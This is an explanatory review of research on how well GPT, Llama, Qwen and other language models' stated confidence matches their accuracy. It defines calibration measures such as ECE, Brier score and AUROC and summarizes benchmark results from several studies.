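# Overconfidence in GPT Models Compared with Llama and Qwen: What They Say About Their Own Certainty

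## What stated confidence is and how overconfidence is measured

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, how sure it is of an answer, and it will generate a number just as it generated the answer. This number is the model's stated confidence (many papers call it verbalized or verbal confidence), and it usually runs from 0 to 100. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80 are right. Models are often overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence is higher than their accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%.

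One claim about overconfidence is that OpenAI's GPT models report extreme confidence, meaning scores at or near the top of the scale, more often than Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The evidence is mixed, partly because "overconfident" can mean several things that require different measurements.

### Asking a model for a number

A prompt that draws out stated confidence can be as simple as this:

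> Which part of a cell produces most of its energy? A) Ribosome B) Nucleus C) Mitochondrion D) Golgi apparatus. Give the letter of your answer, and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it is right. Reply in JSON.

A prompt can instruct a model to give its answer and the probability that it is correct in JSON, a text format that software can read. The model might reply `{"answer": "C", "probability": 95}`, where 95 is its stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attached an instruction like this to each of 200 four-option questions. The prompt also explained that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options.

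Researchers call the choice of prompt, scale and format the elicitation, and it varies a good deal between studies. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability for every option, on a scale from 0 to 1, and told them to make the probabilities sum to 1. When the probabilities did not sum to 1, they divided each by the total. This can lower the measured confidence, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidences models gave to the four options of a question added up to more than 100% on average. If a model gives 90%, 20%, 10% and 0%, for example, the division reduces its confidence in the top option from 90% to 75%.

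Researchers also need a rule for scoring or excluding replies without a usable number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, reasoning that leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most on hard questions look better. Michael and colleagues left out all replies without a usable number, including 54 that hedged with something like "maybe". Those 54 were very few among tens of thousands of replies, but in a small study the same rule could remove many of the least confident answers.

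Some studies infer a model's confidence from its wording rather than from a stated number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how a researcher might use a fixed table or a second model to convert "I am not very sure" into 0.3.

The wording of a prompt affects the confidence a model states. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again with equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 80. So a difference of a few points between two models means little if the numbers come from studies that used different prompts.

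### Token probability and repeated answers

Stated confidence is easy to confuse with two other signals.

A language model builds its text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The token probability of an answer is the probability the model assigned to the words it actually produced. For an answer of several tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean:

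$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the answer, and $t_{<i}$ are the tokens before $t_i$. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

A token probability measures how likely the model was to produce a piece of text, which is not quite the chance that the answer is true. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", even though both give the same answer. Michael and colleagues point out that written reasoning causes another problem, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning is weak. With that caveat, they compared token probabilities with stated confidences for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities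 tended to be higher, and the stated confidences were often slightly better calibrated.

Training may explain some of this. Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by instruction tuning, often using human ratings of its replies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such training can damage the calibration of token probabilities. Asking the model for a number can then work better than reading those probabilities. But Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's chance of being right.

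The other signal is agreement among repeated answers, or self-consistency. The researcher asks the same question $n$ times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the most common answer appears:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{f}{n}$$

If seven of ten replies are "Paris", the agreement is 0.7. A model can repeat the same mistake, so wrong answers can also have high agreement. Meyer and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and sampled three more answers to each question. One model made nine errors, and on four of them all three extra answers matched the wrong answer. The same happened on two of the other model's eight errors.

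Comparisons of GPT with Llama and Qwen rely heavily on stated confidence because measuring it takes one run and no access to the model's internals. Companies that sell access to a closed model often restrict its token probabilities. For GPT-4o, Michael and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, so they had to enter zero for any answer option not among them.

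### The four measures

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Let $p_i$ be its stated confidence on question $i$, divided by 100, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. This measure can miss both because they can cancel out. A model that is far too sure on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones (a common pattern) may have a gap near zero.

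Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents much of this cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy inside each bin, and averages these distances, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

$B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar y_b$ are the mean confidence and accuracy in that bin. The result depends on where the bins fall, which matters when confidence is extreme. For example, a model might give 100% confidence to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 90% to fifty others, all of them right. A single bin from 90% to 100% has a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, so the ECE is zero. Michael and colleagues gave scores of exactly 100% their own bin, which would give the same model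 an ECE of 0.10. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$, so the model gets the best expected score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term depends on how often the model is right, so a Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but Gemini was right more often (82.7% against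 76.0%) and had the higher ECE (0.086 against 0.069).

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", ignores the level of the numbers and looks only at their order. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$. Then, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

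An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On their 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures are rough because there were only nine and eight errors to rank. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since agreement with three extra samples can take only a few values.

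### Three claims about GPT

The statement that GPT models are more overconfident than Llama and Qwen could mean any of the following:

1. GPT models put more of their scores at the top of the scale.
2. GPT models have a larger overconfidence gap.
3. GPT models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

Counting scores at the top of the scale requires a cut-off but no answer key. Because stated scores cluster on round numbers, moving the cut-off from 95 to 96 can change the count a lot. Calculating the gap between stated confidence and accuracy requires both the scores and the accuracy. AUROC is the usual measure of how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

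A model can state higher confidence than another and still be less overconfident. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gives a confidence of 100 every time and gets 90 right, so it is overconfident by 10 points. Model B gives 85 every time and gets 60 right, so it is overconfident by 25 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 95 or more | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
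| Overconfidence gap | 10 points | 25 points |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model A's confidence scores are more extreme, but Model B is more overconfident. A study would therefore identify Model A as the problem if it counted only top scores, and Model B if it measured only the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Neither model's scores help find wrong answers, because each model gives all its answers the same score.

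Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration. If Model B gave a confidence of 60 every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would still be 0.24, compared with Model A's 0.10, because it is wrong more often.

Now suppose Model B gave 95 to the 60 answers it got right and 70 to the 40 it got wrong. Its mean confidence would still be 85 and its gap still 25 points, but its AUROC would rise to 1, and a user who checked every answer with a score below 80 would catch every mistake. (Its ECE would get slightly worse, at 0.31, because the scores on its right answers would now be a little too low while those on its wrong answers stayed far too high.)

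A model's confidence scores are saturated when nearly all of them sit at or near the top of the scale, whether its answers are right or wrong. Saturation usually goes with poor separation between right and wrong answers, because tied scores pull the AUROC towards 0.5. But a model that gave 100 to every right answer and 99 to every wrong one would be saturated and still have an AUROC of 1.

### The benchmarks

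Four question sets are common in this research. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. TriviaQA has trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. TruthfulQA has questions with a tempting wrong answer based on a popular misconception. GSM8K has school-level maths word problems that take several steps to solve and have a single number as the answer.

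Accuracy limits how large the gap can be. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models scored 90.0% on MMLU at the highest reasoning setting. Even if that model stated 100% confidence on every question, its gap would be only 10 points. A strong model can therefore look well calibrated on an easy benchmark just because it is right most of the time.

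Free-form answers need a judge, and for TriviaQA Wang and Zhang used another language model, GPT-5.1. A mistake by the judge or in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because a confident, correct answer is marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues audited their TriviaQA questions for such mistakes before computing their AUROC figures.

Researchers often study summarisation with two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with the short highlights its publisher wrote, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. A summary can be partly right, so $y_i$ is no longer simply 0 or 1, and researchers must first decide what the model's confidence should match.

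### The model families

Most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed, meaning that customers can use them through OpenAI's apps or programming interface but cannot download them. The newest belong to the GPT-6 series, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI also makes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including the two gpt-oss models from August 2025. It trained these two with techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its closed models. Comparing GPT models with open-weight models is therefore different from comparing OpenAI's models with Meta's and Alibaba's. The gpt-oss models help separate the two comparisons because, if high stated confidence comes from the way OpenAI trains its models, they should show it too.

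Llama is Meta's open-weight family. Meta's current models are called Muse, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes the open-weight Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Alibaba's Qwen family now also includes both open-weight and closed models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported in November that Alibaba was keeping its new flagship closed, unlike earlier ones. A few weeks later, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

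Research on confidence lags well behind these releases. The GPT and Llama chat models that Michael and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both date from 2024.

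## Studies in which GPT models gave near-maximum scores

Several studies have found that GPT models gave confidence scores of 100, or very close to it, on nearly every answer. The results from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because OpenAI and Meta have since replaced those models several times. The evidence is also incomplete, since none of the comparisons of GPT with Llama below included a Qwen model, and one of the most striking results comes from a study that tested neither Llama nor Qwen.

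### Chat models in 2023

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and Vicuna, a smaller model built on Meta's original LLaMA. The eight sets of questions covered maths word problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP), professional law and business ethics (both from MMLU), common sense, knowledge of sport, working out dates, and counting objects.

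The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. One question was how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half as much white. The reply was "3, 85%".

Most scores fell between 80 and 100, usually on a multiple of five. Xiong and colleagues plotted the scores of four of the five models and found this pattern in all four, so it was not confined to GPT. They suggested that the models were imitating the way people express confidence.

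| Model | Average ECE, eight sets | ECE on GSM8K | Average AUROC, eight sets | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.760 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 | 0.718 | 0.564 | 0.588 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.310 | 0.627 | 0.810 |

In this table, GPT-3 had the worst average ECE and GPT-4 the best, with LLaMA 2 in between. GPT-4 had a lower ECE than LLaMA 2 on all eight datasets, and GPT-3.5 had a lower one on six. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but on GSM8K the models' accuracy was far below their confidence, so the calibration errors there were mainly overconfidence. With this prompt, the results are evidence against the idea that GPT models other than GPT-3 have a larger overconfidence gap than Llama. They are also evidence against the idea that GPT-4's scores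 separate right from wrong answers less well than Llama's, although GPT-4's average AUROC of 0.627 is still poor.

The result that best fits the claim came when Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K. It got 93.6% of the problems right and gave a confidence of 100 every time. Its ECE fell from 0.310 with the basic prompt to 0.064 because its answers were much more accurate. But its AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.5 because every confidence score was the same, so the scores could no longer help identify mistakes.

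GPT-3.5 moved in the same direction. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. Xiong and colleagues reported step-by-step results only for GPT models. Their finding is good evidence that GPT-4 could give near-maximum scores, but LLaMA 2 might have done the same if tested this way.

*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023) compares the models' confidence scores more directly. On the first of its confidence measures, GPT-4 averaged 8.9 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.57, while the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 7.35, with a standard deviation of 1.12. This supports the claim about high scores for GPT-4, though 8.9 is some way short of the maximum. GPT-3.5 averaged only 7.5, about the same as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

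A third study from 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable to stated confidence. The researchers tested whether it could be better calibrated than a model's own probabilities. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and the chat version of LLaMA 2 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science exam set SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Many of the models did not give access to token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the model's probability from the agreement among ten sampled replies.

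The table gives the ECE for this sampled estimate, then the ECE for the confidence the model stated when asked for one answer and a probability.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in all nine cases. The Claude models were less consistent, and Claude 1 did better with stated confidence only on TriviaQA. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so these figures may not be on quite the same scale as those of Xiong and colleagues.

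These results give little evidence that GPT models were more overconfident than LLaMA 2. GPT-4 was clearly better calibrated on TriviaQA and somewhat better on TruthfulQA, while LLaMA 2 was slightly better than both GPT models on SciQ. Tian and colleagues concluded that LLaMA 2's stated confidence was generally worse than that of the GPT models. Their tables do not count extreme scores, so they do not show which models gave near-maximum scores most often. The tables also do not isolate how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, because the reported "AUC", unlike AUROC, depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

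On TruthfulQA, the prompt affected calibration more than the choice of model did. Tian and colleagues also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and took the most probable one as the answer. This cut the ECE from 0.350 to 0.198 for GPT-4, from 0.389 to 0.203 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.386 to 0.231 for LLaMA 2. Under either prompt, the models differed from one another by at most 0.039.

### A confidence of 99.8 on word problems

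*Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that GPT models used the very top of the confidence scale more than Llama did. In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Google's PaLM 2 a hundred GSM8K math problems each. The prompt asked for an answer with a confidence in brackets and forbade any working. They also asked the models to label a hundred sentences as positive or negative.

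Because ECE hides the direction of an error, they introduced a signed version, which they called net calibration error. It keeps the sign of the difference in each bin:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar y_b - \bar p_b\right) = \bar y - \bar p = -G$$

Here $\bar y$ is overall accuracy and $\bar p$ is mean confidence. The sum does not depend on the bins, so NCE is the overconfidence gap $G$ with its sign reversed, and a negative NCE means overconfidence. The table below gives the gap in percentage points.

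| Model | Word problems: mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Sentiment: mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 93% | 6.8 | 78.5% | 92% | −13.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 25% | 74.8 | 76.9% | 77% | −0.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | 94.7% | 43% | 51.7 | 80.6% | 91% | −10.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 99.6% | 56% | 43.6 | 79.4% | 90% | −10.6 |

On this benchmark, GPT models gave more extreme confidence scores than Llama. A GPT model's scores averaged 99.8% over 100 problems, which leaves almost no room for variation, whereas LLaMA 2's averaged 94.7%.

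But PaLM 2 was almost as extreme, so the pattern was not limited to OpenAI's models. The choice of cut-off also affects the comparison. Nearly all the scores from all four models were 90 or above, so a count of scores over 90 would have shown little difference between GPT and LLaMA 2. The order reversed on the sentiment task, where LLaMA 2 stated slightly more confidence than either GPT model and none of the four models was overconfident on average.

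On the word problems, GPT-3.5 had the same mean confidence as GPT-4 but got only a quarter of the answers right. Its overconfidence gap was therefore 23 points wider than LLaMA 2's, while GPT-4's was 45 points narrower than LLaMA 2's. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked whether GPT-4 was better calibrated or just right more often. The second explanation seems much more likely for these problems, since the two GPT models were equally confident.

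There are also reasons to be cautious about GPT-4's good result. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran each task only once, and the problem numbers in their appendix go up to 7,457. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 problems, so they must have used problems from the training set, which AI developers are free to train on. That might help explain how GPT-4 got 93% right without showing any working. Xiong and colleagues had similarly barred explanations but measured an ECE of 0.310 for GPT-4 on GSM8K, compared with 0.072 here.

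### Logic questions and causal questions

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) report the most extreme scores in this literature. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight model Mistral Large 2, but no Llama or Qwen model.

In one task, the model had to call each of 250 arguments valid or invalid. The other had 187 stories, each followed by a yes-or-no question about what caused what. In one story, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and another wire touch a battery at the same time, and the question is whether the black wire caused the short circuit. The model had to say how a typical person would answer. After each reply, the researchers asked the model how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

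| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: scores of exactly 100 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Logic: scores of 95 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logic: accuracy | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Causal: scores of 95 or more | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| Causal: accuracy | 67% | 71% | 68% |
| Causal: accuracy when the score was 95 or more | 80% | 72% | 71% |
| Causal: accuracy when the score was below 95 | 60% | 71% | 56% |

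On the logic questions, both GPT models gave a confidence score of 100 every time, although they got about a third of the answers wrong. Mistral gave 100 to 79% of its answers and 95 to the rest, so the GPT models were more extreme with a cut-off of 100 but no different with a cut-off of 95. The overconfidence gaps were also fairly close, at about 38 points for GPT-4o, 34 for GPT-4 Turbo and 31 for Mistral.

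GPT-4o gave near-maximum scores less often on the causal questions than on the logic questions, even though the confidence question was the same. It gave scores of 95 or more for only 40% of its causal answers, compared with 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and 86% for Mistral, which did so most often. One possible reason for the difference between the tasks is that an argument is either valid or not, while a question about what a typical person would say leaves some room for doubt.

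GPT-4o's confidence scores on the causal questions were also somewhat useful. It was right 80% of the time when it gave a score of 95 or more and 60% of the time otherwise, a difference that Pawitan and Holmes found unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was practically the same in both groups. If the scores are split into two groups at 95, the figures in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.61 for GPT-4o, 0.54 for Mistral and 0.50 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the logic questions, both GPT models had an AUROC of 0.5.

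Models did not always keep an answer after giving it a confidence score of 100. In separate sessions, Pawitan and Holmes followed each answer with "Please think again carefully". GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers to the logic questions and GPT-4 Turbo changed 88%, although the two had stated identical confidence. Mistral changed 98%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 45% as a result of its changes.

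Pawitan and Holmes also asked for fair betting odds on the causal answers. GPT-4o offered even odds 55% of the time, which would normally imply 50% confidence in its answer. They suspected that it had misunderstood the question. Either way, asking differently produced a very different measure of GPT-4o's confidence.

A newer study suggests that how high a model's confidence scores are often depends on the model and has little to do with the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages and found large, very consistent differences in their mean confidence. For five of the six, the scores either didn't help identify the right answers or tended to be higher for wrong ones.

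### Easy and hard questions

If a model gives high confidence scores by default, its scores should fall too little as questions get harder. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They took high-school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, and expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA, a multiple-choice set written by people who have a PhD or are studying for one.

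The table shows accuracy and ECE when the researchers asked only for an answer and a confidence. Each figure is the plain average over the three subjects.

| Level | GPT-4o: accuracy | ECE | Llama 3: accuracy | ECE | Claude 3: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 0.120 | 72% | 0.171 | 66% | 0.247 |
| College | 74% | 0.201 | 66% | 0.214 | 64% | 0.257 |
| Expert | 49% | 0.373 | 40% | 0.425 | 36% | 0.491 |

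All three models became much worse calibrated as the questions got harder, and GPT-4o had the lowest ECE at every level. This is evidence against a larger overconfidence gap in GPT models, at least compared with Llama 3.

The figures also limit how high the average scores can have been, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On the expert questions, mean confidence was at most about 86% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 3, so neither model averaged near 100%. GPT-4o may have stated slightly higher confidence than Llama 3, but its accuracy was also about 9 points higher, which is enough to explain its lower calibration error.

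*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found a similar tie between GPT-4o and a Llama model, and much larger differences within each family. It derived a measure of confidence from the models' own reports, which was somewhat lower than the confidence they stated directly. It then estimated how often each model would be right when this measure was at 100%. The estimate was 82% for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, 89% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 70% for Llama 3.2, and only 39% for the much older GPT-3.5. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident, but the later GPT models were no more overconfident than the Llama models.

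### Confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer was itself part of the problem, and that a model might judge its chances better if it did not have to answer first. They called their alternative answer-free confidence estimation. It works in two separate steps:

1. The researcher gives the model ten questions and asks it to estimate how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering them.
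2. In another prompt, the researcher gives it the same ten questions and asks only for the answers.

If the model estimates 6 correct answers out of 10, its confidence for the group is 60%. If it gets 4 right, its accuracy is 40% and it is overconfident by 20 points.

To see whether the result depended on leaving out the answers, they also tried a quiz prompt, in which the model answered the ten questions and, in the same reply, estimated how many it had got right. The figures below are ECEs averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level.

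| Model | Confidence with each answer | Quiz of ten, with answers | Estimate without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3 | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |

These averages come from the separate results for each subject and level. The paper's own column of averages swaps the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3. As a result, Xu and colleagues report a 58% fall in ECE for GPT-4o, when that was Claude 3's result and GPT-4o's ECE fell by about 43%.

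All three models did better without the answers than with the quiz, so the improvement does not come just from grouping the questions. The answer-free prompt also nearly removed the differences between the models. The gap between the average ECEs of GPT-4o and Claude 3 fell from 0.100 with the ordinary prompt to 0.006 with the answer-free one. A ranking of models by overconfidence can therefore depend heavily on the prompt, which is a problem for any general claim about GPT and Llama.

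The method could make models too cautious on easy questions. Llama 3 got 90% of the college biology questions right under both prompts, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.171 when it estimated its score without answering.

Xu and colleagues also tested the answer-free method with GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models find hard. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o got 31% right and stated an average confidence of 87%, a gap of 56 points. With the answer-free method, it got 36% right and its average estimate was 25%, so it went from very overconfident to somewhat underconfident. They report an ECE of 0.06 for the answer-free method, which cannot be correct if the averages are, because an 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy means an ECE of at least 0.11. They did not run this test on Llama 3.

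The answer-free estimates also changed with the role that Xu and colleagues asked the models to play. All three models gave higher estimates as an expert than as a layman, even though their accuracy hardly changed. Xiong and colleagues had found a much smaller effect when they told GPT-3.5 that it was "a confident GPT" (ECE 0.274) or "a cautious GPT" (ECE 0.281).

A more basic limitation of the method is that a single estimate for ten questions, even a well-calibrated one, cannot show which answers are wrong, so it doesn't help someone decide which to check.

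## Studies in which GPT models judged their own answers better than open-weight models did

In several studies, GPT models had smaller overconfidence gaps than Llama or Qwen models. This can happen because a GPT model stated lower confidence, or because it stated similar confidence and got more answers right. The difference between the gaps of two models, A and B, splits into exactly these two parts:

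$$G_A - G_B = (\bar p_A - \bar p_B) - (\bar y_A - \bar y_B)$$

Here $\bar p$ is mean confidence and $\bar y$ is accuracy. If only the second bracket favours A, A is better at answering the questions but not necessarily at judging its answers. A model could also lower its average confidence by giving lower scores to everything, so lower average confidence doesn't prove good judgment. Better evidence would be confidence that is lower on the questions the model is likely to get wrong.

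### Predicting the age at which someone dies

Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval that separates confidence from accuracy unusually well. They used it as one of six question sets in a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to their main analyses in advance. The eleven models they tested were GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and seven models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They did not test a Qwen model.

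Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. For example, for an American man who has reached 25, it might guess 78 and state 35% confidence that this is within five years.

The researchers could calculate the true probability from US government life tables. These give the chance $q_i$ that a person of a given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. If the person has reached age $a$ and the model guesses $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, the true chance is

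$$p(k, r \mid a) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. Suppose that 10% of men who reach 90 die at 90, and 20% of those who reach 91 die at 91. A man of 90 then has a 10% chance of dying at 90 and a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% chance of dying at 91.

A model's score is the average true chance that its guesses are right, and perfect guesses would score 56.8%. Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, with difficulty defined as one minus the best achievable chance of being right. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't fall as questions get harder, and a slope of 0 means it falls as much as it should.

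| Model | Mean confidence | Score | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o and the larger Llama guessed ages about equally well, but Llama's stated confidence was 12 points higher. GPT-4o was therefore less overconfident almost entirely because it stated lower confidence. GPT-4o's confidence also changed more with difficulty. This comparison is the study's best evidence that GPT-4o judged its answers better than a Llama model did.

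The smaller Llama had almost the same mean confidence as GPT-4o, so its larger gap came from worse guesses. But its slope of 0.94 shows that its confidence hardly changed between hard and easy questions, which can't be seen from the average alone.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, did about as well as o3, so these results don't show a general advantage for closed models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 across the five reasoning models and 0.48 across the other six.

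Some models may also have memorized the life tables during training. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's replies, 50% of o3's, 7% of the larger Llama's and none of GPT-4o's. When the researchers kept only the replies with no such evidence, the larger Llama's ECE fell to 0.093, close to GPT-4o's 0.084. The comparison is uneven because it covers 238 questions for Llama and 706 for GPT-4o, and Llama's were easier on average. The two models' slopes barely changed.

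### The hard-easy effect

When the margin was one year, the models in LifeEval stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were too cautious, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have reported it in people since the 1970s. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes how people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

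Xu and colleagues reported the effect in GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 a year before Michael and colleagues, who include the same Moore, presented it as a new finding in AI models. Using their answer-free method, Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's confidence followed its accuracy more closely than Llama 3's or Claude 3's did, which agrees with the LifeEval slopes.

The effect may sound like a bias, but noise is enough to produce it. Suppose a model's true chance of being right on a question is $q$, which averages $\mu$ over all questions. The model has only a noisy signal of it, $s = q + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Because the signal is unreliable, the best simple estimate lies somewhere between the signal and the overall average:

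$$c = \mu + k(s - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

For all the questions with the same true chance $q$, the noise averages out, and mean overconfidence is

$$E[c \mid q] - q = (1-k)(\mu - q)$$

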